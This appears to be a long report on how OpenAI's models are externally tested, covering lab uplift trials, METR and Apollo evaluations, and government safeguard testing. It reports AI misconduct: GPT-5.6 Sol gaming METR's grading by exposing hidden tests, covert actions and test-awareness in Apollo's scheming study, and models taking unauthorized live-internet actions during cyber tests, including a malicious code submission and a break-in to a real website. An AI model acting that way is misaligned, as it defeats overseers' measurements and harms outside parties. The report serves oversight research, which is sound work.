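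That is a fair description of the averages, but the study could detect only very large effects, so it didn't show that GPT-4 was harmless. OpenAI noted that the usual statistical methods mainly protect against false alarms, whereas in a test for catastrophic risk a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. It also admitted that it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous.

The difference between experts and students is even harder to interpret. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students may have gained less because they knew less biology or because their model refused more often.

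OpenAI's staff led the study, and the participants signed NDAs. OpenAI withheld the questions and grading guides, for good reason, but published its method, results and limitations in more detail than it usually gives for red teaming. It used the same approach with Gryphon for the GPT-4o system card in August 2024 and rated the model's biological risk as low.

Neither test could show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory. OpenAI listed this among the limitations of the January study and noted that bioterrorism had remained rare even though dangerous information was easy to find. From this it inferred that access to laboratories and practical expertise were probably the greater obstacles.

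### What OpenAI and Los Alamos planned

In July 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it was working with Los Alamos on what it called the first laboratory experiment with a model that could see and speak. The model was GPT-4o, including a real-time voice system that OpenAI had not yet released. A participant who didn't recognize a piece of equipment could point a camera at it and ask, instead of describing it in writing.

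The partners planned to have both experts and novices carry out harmless procedures, such as growing cells, separating them, or introducing new genetic material into an organism, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The researchers would measure how many tasks people completed, and how accurately, with and without the model.

Researchers have to use stand-in tasks because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Beginners who fail at a routine procedure even with a model's help would probably fail at a more difficult and dangerous one, but success at the routine procedure doesn't show that they could complete the dangerous one.

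From the start, the study was meant to explore both the benefits and the risks of AI in the laboratory. Tejal Patwardhan, a technical lead on OpenAI's preparedness team, told Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) that testing models where scientists work was a first step toward realizing the models' potential. Nick Generous of Los Alamos told Axios that he wanted to identify and reduce any risks before they became a problem. A model that makes a beginner competent in the laboratory is both a better product and a greater hazard, so the same measurement can serve both aims.

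### What happened in the laboratory

The published experiment was smaller and simpler than the plan. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), Los Alamos scientists reported on ten laboratory employees who spent three days trying to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein related to insulin. None had done this kind of work before. Five used the internet alone, and five also had ChatGPT with the reasoning model o1. Anyone who failed could try again.

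| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on all three measures, but only by one or two people. If ChatGPT made no difference, a lead at least as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare. The findings are compatible with a large benefit or none. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary published before the paper, overstated them by saying they showed ways AI could improve novices' skills.

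The researchers tried the voice-and-vision system but dropped it. Some volunteers found it interrupted them with too many questions, some disliked its voice, and some struggled to give the camera a good view of their work. The paper has no comparison of experts with and without a model, so half of the original question remains unanswered.

Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching the volunteers than from counting successes. ChatGPT invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which confused people who couldn't tell they were wrong. This suggested that refusing to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines could be a safeguard. But it would also inconvenience many students and technicians, so a developer would need better evidence before adopting it.

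The Los Alamos researchers doubt that an uplift study should aim for a single yes-or-no answer. They would prefer to record the mistakes people make at each step, because people and circumstances vary so much. Such a record helps in designing safeguards, but a company still has to decide whether to release a model, and OpenAI's rules require it to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold.

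They also suggest, as a rough guide, that the group with AI should be at least as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, so a pilot is far from conclusive. A group of five would be large enough only if the attacker had at least a 20% chance of giving up.

### Safeguards before the evidence

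The Los Alamos paper appeared at the end of 2025, after OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5. There is no public sign that its results affected the release of any model.

OpenAI had already decided to act before this kind of evidence was available. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), it predicted that its next models would reach the "High" level in biology, which it defines as the ability to give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. The company said it was investing in laboratory studies of novices and putting safeguards in place in the meantime. The following month, in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

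This order was sensible, since filters and monitoring take months to build and a laboratory study takes at least as long. The drawback is that legitimate biologists may not get useful detail from a model. Good measurements could show whether the restrictions are too strict or too weak.

OpenAI has kept mentioning the Los Alamos work but has said little about its findings. In January 2025, almost a year before the paper came out, the company called the collaboration "successful". In December 2025 and again in July 2026, it wrote that the partners had developed evaluations of how scientists could safely use multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. OpenAI gave no results in either announcement, and the published comparison used o1 rather than the voice-and-vision system.

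### A trial with 153 beginners

The research organization Active Site ran a much larger experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups, as they describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group had only the internet. The other also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content.

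The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five harmless tasks that together represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether more people would complete the three core tasks with AI than without it.

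The trial found no benefit from AI. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But success was so rare that this comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helps. When the researchers chose the size of the trial, they assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

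Other results suggest some benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

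After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a moderate disadvantage, and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI help gives any benefit.

This is the best public evidence on the question, and it makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for people like these participants. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the study doesn't set an upper limit on the danger. Many participants used the models poorly, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify a problem. The models often recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials, which newer models may do less often.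 An attacker could also have more than eight weeks or already be a trained biologist.

Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the trial's AI group and 12% of its internet group to complete the core tasks. They had overestimated both the beginners and the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

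### Who paid for the trial and who could stop it

OpenAI had several links to this trial but didn't run it. Active Site received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI co-founded, and from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues thank three OpenAI employees, including Lama Ahmad, who worked on external testing, for help with design and operations. They also thank staff from five other technology companies.

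According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The Frontier Model Forum had promised in *Latest from the FMF* that an independent advisory board of biosafety and security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on that board, so it was not fully independent of the funders.

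The board authorized publication, and the researchers released their analysis code with the paper. This is somewhat reassuring, but the main result was favorable to AI companies, so outsiders can't tell how the board would have handled a finding that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. Security experts would have had good reason to delay such a paper, but a delay would also have served the commercial interests of the Forum's members.

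The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a METR article by one of the trial's authors. That is almost twice the original budget of OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, but the article describes skilled staff as a greater constraint than money. Four people worked on the project for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

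Developers therefore still rely on faster methods before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for instance, assessed one of OpenAI's 2026 models using tests of knowledge and tasks for AI agents. METR's article proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether such tests predict what people can do. The Los Alamos researchers similarly concluded that a group of organizations could run a few large studies to find where models help, then build tests of those points that developers can repeat cheaply.

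OpenAI has also sponsored laboratory work to test what a model itself could contribute to biology. In December 2025 it described an experiment with the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 improved a standard procedure over several rounds. The experiment doesn't show how much a beginner could do with the model's help.

### From one experiment to a supply of models

While the Los Alamos scientists were still working on their study, the relationship between OpenAI and the national laboratories grew in another direction.

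| Date | Arrangement | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Laboratory study at Los Alamos | Risk measurement |
| January 2025 | Reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer | Science and national security |
| 2025 | Session for more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories | Science and feedback on the models |
| December 2025 | Memorandum with the Department of Energy | Future scientific projects |
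| July 2026 | Subsidized access, credits and discounts | Science and product adoption |

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes an agreement to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, at Los Alamos. Scientists there would share it with colleagues at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the two other nuclear weapons laboratories. The uses OpenAI listed ranged from particle physics and disease to nuclear security. For nuclear security, it promised a selective review of each use and advice on AI safety from employees with security clearances. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 2025 Venado was on a classified network and running o3.

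Some of the work on Venado may concern biological risk. The trade publication ExecutiveGov lists guardrails against biological threats among the planned research areas. Because the network is classified, outsiders cannot find out how much of this research takes place or what the results are.

At the AI Jam Session for 1,000 scientists, participants tried models on problems from their own fields and assessed the answers. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) explains that their structured feedback would inform the development of future systems. The session resembled a red-teaming campaign with 20 times as many experts as GPT-4's, except that the scientists were mainly looking for ways the models could help them. OpenAI gained expert judgment that would be expensive to buy, and the laboratories learned what the models could do.

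The December 2025 memorandum set up a way for OpenAI and the department to share information and discuss later agreements. It supports the Genesis Mission, a federal program that aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised $4 million in access to Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 researchers, and $3 million in API credits for two large scientific projects. It also offered researchers up to $10 million worth of API use for $2.5 million.

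At list prices, these offers are worth up to $14.5 million to the researchers, more than seven times the cost of the Active Site trial. None of this is cash, but it shows what the partnership now emphasizes. One of the two projects is a search for better superconductors, and the other is a map of which scientific advances AI may already make possible. OpenAI didn't announce a larger version of the Los Alamos experiment. Like the Daybreak credits, the Codex access (about $2,000 per researcher) may lead to later purchases, in this case with public money.

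Risk measurement remains part of OpenAI's plans. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promises vetted institutions, including national laboratories, access to its more capable biology models. It also promises tests of both misuse and defensive benefits, and says it will publish high-level findings where this doesn't create new dangers. The plan sets no dates, budgets or sample sizes for the tests.

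### A laboratory with its own mandate and its own secrets

Los Alamos had its own reasons to study biological risk. A White House executive order, since revoked, had asked the Department of Energy's laboratories to help evaluate advanced models. The laboratory had also set up a group to study AI risks (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). The paper credits two Los Alamos scientists with the idea for the study, although OpenAI helped plan it and presented it as an extension of its own earlier tests.

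The laboratory paid for the experiment from its internal research fund, so public money paid for a test that was useful to OpenAI. OpenAI provided technical advice and access to its models, but none of the paper's authors worked for the company. By these measures, the study was much more independent than the written test of January 2024, which OpenAI designed with a contractor and published itself.

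Los Alamos could probably have run the published comparison without OpenAI's help, because the task was harmless and o1 was available to ordinary subscribers from December 2024. The partnership also offered access to an unreleased voice system, but the researchers dropped that part of the work. Active Site needed the developers' cooperation more because it used models without their usual biological filters.

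Control over publication is more complicated at a weapons laboratory than at a university. Los Alamos published a paper with weak results and a frank account of what went wrong, which suggests that OpenAI didn't block unflattering details. But the terms of their agreement are hard to find, and the laboratory must also protect classified information. A government scientist who reveals classified findings may go to prison, a harsher penalty than the lawsuit OpenAI could bring against an outside tester who breaks an NDA.

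The government can impose this kind of secrecy whether or not OpenAI wants it. If a classified study found that a model gave serious help with a weapon, the government could warn the company and demand changes without telling anyone else. That might be the safest way to handle the details, but the public couldn't tell whether the result was reassuring or alarming, or whether the study had taken place at all.

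Under the newer agreements, the laboratories' scientists use OpenAI's models in their daily work, some at a steep discount, and selected laboratory leaders get early access to new models and features. A laboratory that depends on OpenAI's models is in a weaker position to criticize the company than Los Alamos was in 2024, when the partnership consisted of a single experiment. There is no evidence that the agreements have influenced a finding.

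## 2023 to summer 2026: evaluation organizations and government institutes

OpenAI also lets outside organizations test its models before release, when a bad result can still change what it releases. This began with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Before then, a small team at the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines and acquire money and computing power without human help.

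OpenAI counted this work as part of its red teaming. It gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but no means of fine-tuning them. The team never had access to the final version, which had improved in ways that mattered for the test. The team's preliminary experiments suggested that the early versions were ineffective at replicating themselves. On its website that year, the team, now called METR, described its work as experimental and wrote that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

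### From one evaluation to regular testing

By the end of 2023 the team had taken its new name. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) argued that an AI system able to gather resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles could have far-reaching effects that are hard to predict. Measuring that ability early would give developers time to improve their security and monitoring.

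The *Evaluation reports* list on METR's website has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024, and then seven on OpenAI's models by November 2025. METR accepts no payment for these reports. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without involving either company, since anyone can download those models. But it needs OpenAI's cooperation to test a model before release or to see more of it than a customer can.

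In August 2024, OpenAI signed voluntary agreements on research and testing with the US and UK government institutes, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). By the time OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, five outside bodies had tested early checkpoints or release candidates.

| Tester | What it examined in o3 |
|---|---|
| US institute (now CAISI) | Cyber and biological capabilities |
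| UK AISI | Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, autonomy, and an early version of the safeguards |
| METR | Autonomy, and cheating on tasks |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | Skill at attacking computer systems |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and strategic deception |

OpenAI gave this list to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices. Some testers used model versions without filters or without training to refuse harmful requests. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a cap. OpenAI did not report letting anyone fine-tune o3 or examine its internal workings. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests of its own model.

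### The dispute over testing time

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) said the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter and concerned both employees and outside groups. In *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, Chivers (2025) linked the cut to worries about a race between AI developers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that GPT-4's testers had had six months and quoted a current tester who called the new pace "reckless".

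METR's reports support part of this account. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's February 2025 release, according to a copy of its report kept by the Longterm Wiki. A few days after the Financial Times story, METR wrote that it had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini in "a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* also quoted METR's view that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage its risks.

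OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 was more than two weeks. This is consistent with the press reports, because other testers may have had much less time. GPT-4's testers had access for months but each spent at most 40 hours on the model, so comparisons between the two testing periods need some care.

An OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the story, pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing and handling severe risks. OpenAI said in a transparency report published on April 15 that red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. But GPT-4o was a 2024 model, so the example did not address the complaint about newer models.

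A few days of testing can be enough to find a dangerous ability, but they are poor evidence that a model lacks one. A model may fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a missing file or a fault in the software that lets it use a computer. Testers need time to read the failed attempts, repair what they can and try again. In September 2024, METR found that o1-preview did no better on its tasks than the best public models, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do.

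### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a dated log of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025.

| November 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 | OpenAI lets METR read the checkpoint's chain of thought, and METR sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 | METR receives a second checkpoint |
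| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI confirms that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report for review |
| 19 | METR publishes its report |

METR therefore had two days between the warning and its first draft. All the results in the final report date from after the warning, except those labeled as coming from the early checkpoint.

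METR's main measurement is the "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of 170 software tasks, mostly by timing people, then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours and 17 minutes in August, so the new model was on the existing trend.

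METR used the model's chain of thought to help check whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. METR's staff and a monitoring program looked through 81 transcripts. The program flagged seven as possible sandbagging, but the staff judged all seven to be false alarms. METR considered the sample too small for confident conclusions.

METR asked OpenAI about matters it could not test from outside: whether training had given the model a reason to hide its thinking, whether OpenAI had evidence against METR's results, and whether OpenAI knew of techniques that would greatly improve the model's performance. OpenAI's answers were reassuring. METR published a summary of them and stated that it had assumed they were true without verifying them. After using an earlier version of this list of questions for GPT-5, METR (2025) reported that the answers had made it more confident in its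 measurements. But the answers are OpenAI's own account, so they offer little to a reader who doubts the company's word.

### Who approves the report

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information and that OpenAI would not approve the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

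Lucas Sato of METR listed on a web forum what was cut from METR's GPT-5 report in such a review: details and wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI six days before publication. Outsiders can see from his list what kind of material is missing, but they can't check whether it was sensitive.

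The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 are stricter than METR's informal understanding. The written approval requirement covers the output of any model version that the public can't use on the tester's planned publication date. An early checkpoint or a version without safeguards may never be released to the public, so the restriction can continue after the model launches. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets.

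The system card is a separate channel, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into it. OpenAI shows evaluators any summary of their work before release. Constantin reported that OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. They include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

METR's refusal of payment doesn't loosen any of these controls, and it still needs OpenAI's permission to see the next model.

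### OpenAI's advice to its testers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, gives guidance on how outsiders should test its models. It focuses on the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may finish it in a better one. Performance also depends on the computing budget. In UK AISI's cyber tests, a tenfold increase in tokens raised performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget.

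OpenAI therefore wants testers to report the harness and budget they used and whether they were comparing models, measuring one model's best performance or testing its safeguards. It also lists ways a score can be misleading. A model may refuse tasks, recognize them from its training data or underperform on purpose, and some tasks may be impossible to solve because of design errors.

This is sound advice, and much of it corrects errors that would make a model look safer than it is. But OpenAI also asks testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, since that is how many people use the models. This gives an OpenAI product a place in outside tests. METR had tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, far below the result from METR's own harness. That suggests a tester who ran only the Codex baseline could badly underestimate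 a model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the score METR would not stand behind

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up Codex and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR (2026) worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff again approved the text, which METR published on June 26, 2026.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the rules instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

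Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30%, which suggests a time horizon below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. The tester could also discard the four attempts that involved cheating, which leaves three successes out of six, but this reduces the already scarce evidence about long tasks.

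METR normally counts cheating as failure. That may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. But counting cheating as success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at programming. The choice made a modest difference for earlier models but determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Time horizon if cheating counts as failure | If cheating counts as success |
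|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | about 6 hours | about 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 hours | more than 270 hours |

When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That figure is also below the worst case of about 13 hours that METR's November report projected for April 2026. A figure of more than 270 hours would have broken the trend on which METR bases its risk forecasts.

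METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR also believed the model was below the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place before developing a model further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, made the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower "High" level. METR's report doesn't endorse that claim.

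OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model cheated on tasks and made up research results, R&D World reported. OpenAI had also told METR about misbehavior inside the company. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports obvious misconduct would probably notice worse misconduct.

METR also pointed out that this reasoning could fail, because a later model that misbehaves less may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a test of the finished model can't distinguish the two, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems. METR had no access to those systems at OpenAI in June 2026, five months before the company announced that assessors would work on its premises.

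### Apollo and the models that recognized a test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research had a similar difficulty when they tried to train misconduct out of two models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the two organizations measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. They found these actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in models from Google and Anthropic.

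The researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini on a short set of principles. These forbid covert actions and deception, and require the model to report violations and refuse tasks it can't do honestly. The models learned to reason about the principles before acting. The researchers tested whether this behavior carried over to unfamiliar situations using 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, which different people had built separately from the training material.

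Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained. Deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, on OpenAI's own test of conversations designed to resemble real use, such as those where ChatGPT might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. The two kinds of test use different methods, so their results are not directly comparable, and OpenAI did not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

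One possible reason is that the models often noticed they were in a test. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's chain of thought, it acted covertly more often, and adding such remarks had the opposite effect. The training against scheming also made the models more aware of tests, so some of the thirtyfold reduction may come from models behaving well because they suspected someone was watching. Ordinary training to improve a model's abilities increased this awareness too, so the problem is likely to grow.

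Apollo again found signs that a model suspected it was being tested when it evaluated GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to OpenAI's guidance for testers. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, a good sign that it was not sandbagging. But in 52% of the transcripts, its chain of thought showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which Apollo could not have learned from the scores alone. Apollo found no such signs in a version of the test without that incentive.

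OpenAI and Apollo collaborated on the study of o3 and o4-mini, each contributing work the other could not easily have done. OpenAI led the training and provided most of the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, and during the project it had limited access to reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. No outsider could have retrained o3 alone, so this is one of the clearer cases of research that depended on OpenAI's participation.

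The study was less independent than an outside evaluation. Apollo built some of the environments used in training, so it was partly assessing its own work, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that the method worked. The separately built tests reduce this concern. The researchers also published full sample transcripts, and they gave the main reason to doubt the thirtyfold figure in the same announcement that reported it.

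### The institutes and the biological safeguards

METR and Apollo mostly study what a model can do or is inclined to do. In 2025 the government institutes also looked for weaknesses in the safeguards on OpenAI's products. In May, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

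The British testers had much more access than participants in OpenAI's biological bounties. They could use prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed, and they could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so the testers could test the others separately, and it did not ban their accounts. The two teams met about once a week. When UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and the testing began again.

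UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct its policy enforcement, and others to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content. Toward the end, UK AISI could still find general ways around the whole system, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. An ordinary user who tried this would probably lose their account before succeeding. OpenAI reports that UK AISI believed the work had made the safeguards substantially stronger.

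OpenAI doesn't say how severe each flaw was or whether it fixed them all. The work mainly gave OpenAI testing capacity, since OpenAI's policy defined misuse and the results were used directly in its products. But the British government also gained detailed knowledge of how a leading developer's safeguards work, which it could use when testing other companies' models.

For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of individual specialists try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, then score how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores are expert opinions about uplift, whereas researchers in the trials at Los Alamos and Active Site observed what beginners managed to do.

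In July 2025, CAISI staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. The staff first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws harmless. They later combined the flaws with a trick that misleads the agent itself, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

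### When the tests reached real systems

Outside testers often evaluate models with safeguards off, and sometimes with internet access, to find out how much harm the models could do. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached real systems during tests by UK AISI and Irregular. OpenAI said these incidents were separate from one involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

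UK AISI tested seven models from several developers on simulated computer networks, where each model had to break in and retrieve a piece of data. It gave them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions between July 25 and 28, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, that model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

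The other two actions came from one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, apparently as a route into the simulated network. That setup did not work, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute attributed the incident partly to its own choices. It had not told the models what internet use was allowed, and it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. These factors do not fully explain the behavior, because some models also went outside the test's limits when they had everything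 they needed to solve the task.

Irregular's incident began when a setup error connected its tests to the internet, although they were supposed to run offline and the models' instructions stated that they had no connection. In one test, the target's invented name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into that website through a basic security flaw, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, paused the tests and notified those affected. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular.

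After these failures, UK AISI decided to keep its tests realistic but limit them more tightly. A test with every safeguard on and no internet access is safer, but it may underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. The institute is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens and detailed controls on network traffic, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. It also planned an independent review by METR.

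OpenAI promised that within weeks it would review its rules for outside testing. The review would cover how it identifies risky tests, when it agrees to internet access or weaker safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when a tester has to stop. It would also set clearer procedures for reporting incidents. UK AISI had told OpenAI about its incident on August 3, six days after discovering it.

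That month, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had made stricter monitoring mandatory whenever it trains or evaluates models with tool access that are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The report doesn't specify whether the rule applies to tests that outsiders run on their own computers. OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of its wider review, so it is unclear what a tester must now do before connecting an OpenAI model to the internet with the safeguards off.

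## 2023–2026: safety grants awarded through other bodies

Since late 2023, OpenAI has contributed to safety funds that other organizations run. By contrast, it chose the recipients itself in the Cybersecurity Grant Program and the Superalignment Fast Grants.

The organization that runs such a fund writes the call for proposals, recruits reviewers and picks the winners, so a researcher who wants to show that OpenAI's methods don't work can apply without asking OpenAI for money. OpenAI still has some influence, because it decides which funds to support and whether to contribute again. That influence is weaker if the fund has many other donors and the people who run it don't answer to OpenAI.

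### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, backed the AI Safety Fund from its start in late 2023. The other donors were the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Together they provided more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

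The Forum doesn't break this total down by donor. Philanthropists paid some of it, and the four companies may not have contributed equally, so OpenAI may not have given a quarter of the $10 million ($2.5 million).

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit outside the industry, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was winding down, and the Forum, the developers' own association, took over. There is no public sign that a company has blocked a project, but researchers with ideas the developers might not welcome have more reason to hesitate than before.

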